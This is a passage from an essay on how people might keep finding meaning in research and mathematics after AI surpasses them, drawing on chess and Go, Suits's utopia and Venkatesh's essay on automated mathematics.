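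Games show that people can still enjoy a challenge that machines have mastered. More people play chess now than before a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that their decisions improved after AI surpassed them, partly because they tried new ideas. But Lee Sedol, who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player there was "an entity that cannot be defeated".

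Research would be harder to preserve in this way than chess, because a theorem needs to be proved only once, while people can keep playing new games against each other. Scientists could hold contests without AI, as chess players do. They would then resemble the seeker of knowledge in Suits's utopia, who lives after every scientific question has been answered and refuses to look up the answers, as someone doing a crossword avoids the solution page.

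People might also keep the job of deciding what is worth knowing. Schwartz's model found many correct connections that specialists thought were dull, until they steered it towards better questions. The mathematician Akshay Venkatesh points out in a 2024 essay on the automation of mathematics that mathematicians value results partly for being difficult. If machines made proofs easy, mathematicians would have to find other reasons to prefer one theorem to another, such as its beauty or what it explains. Hassabis wants AI to propose good conjectures too, but even if a machine could predict what mathematicians would find beautiful, they could still enjoy looking at its conjectures.

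Understanding a proof of something like the Riemann hypothesis takes years of training, though, and students now accept this partly because they hope for a discovery or a career. AI tutors might shorten the training, and some people would do it for love of the subject, just as amateur astronomers observe planets that spacecraft have already photographed. Others would need teachers, classmates and a deadline. Universities could provide all three, along with much of the structure that Jahoda found in jobs, if governments were willing to pay for courses that didn't lead to a job.
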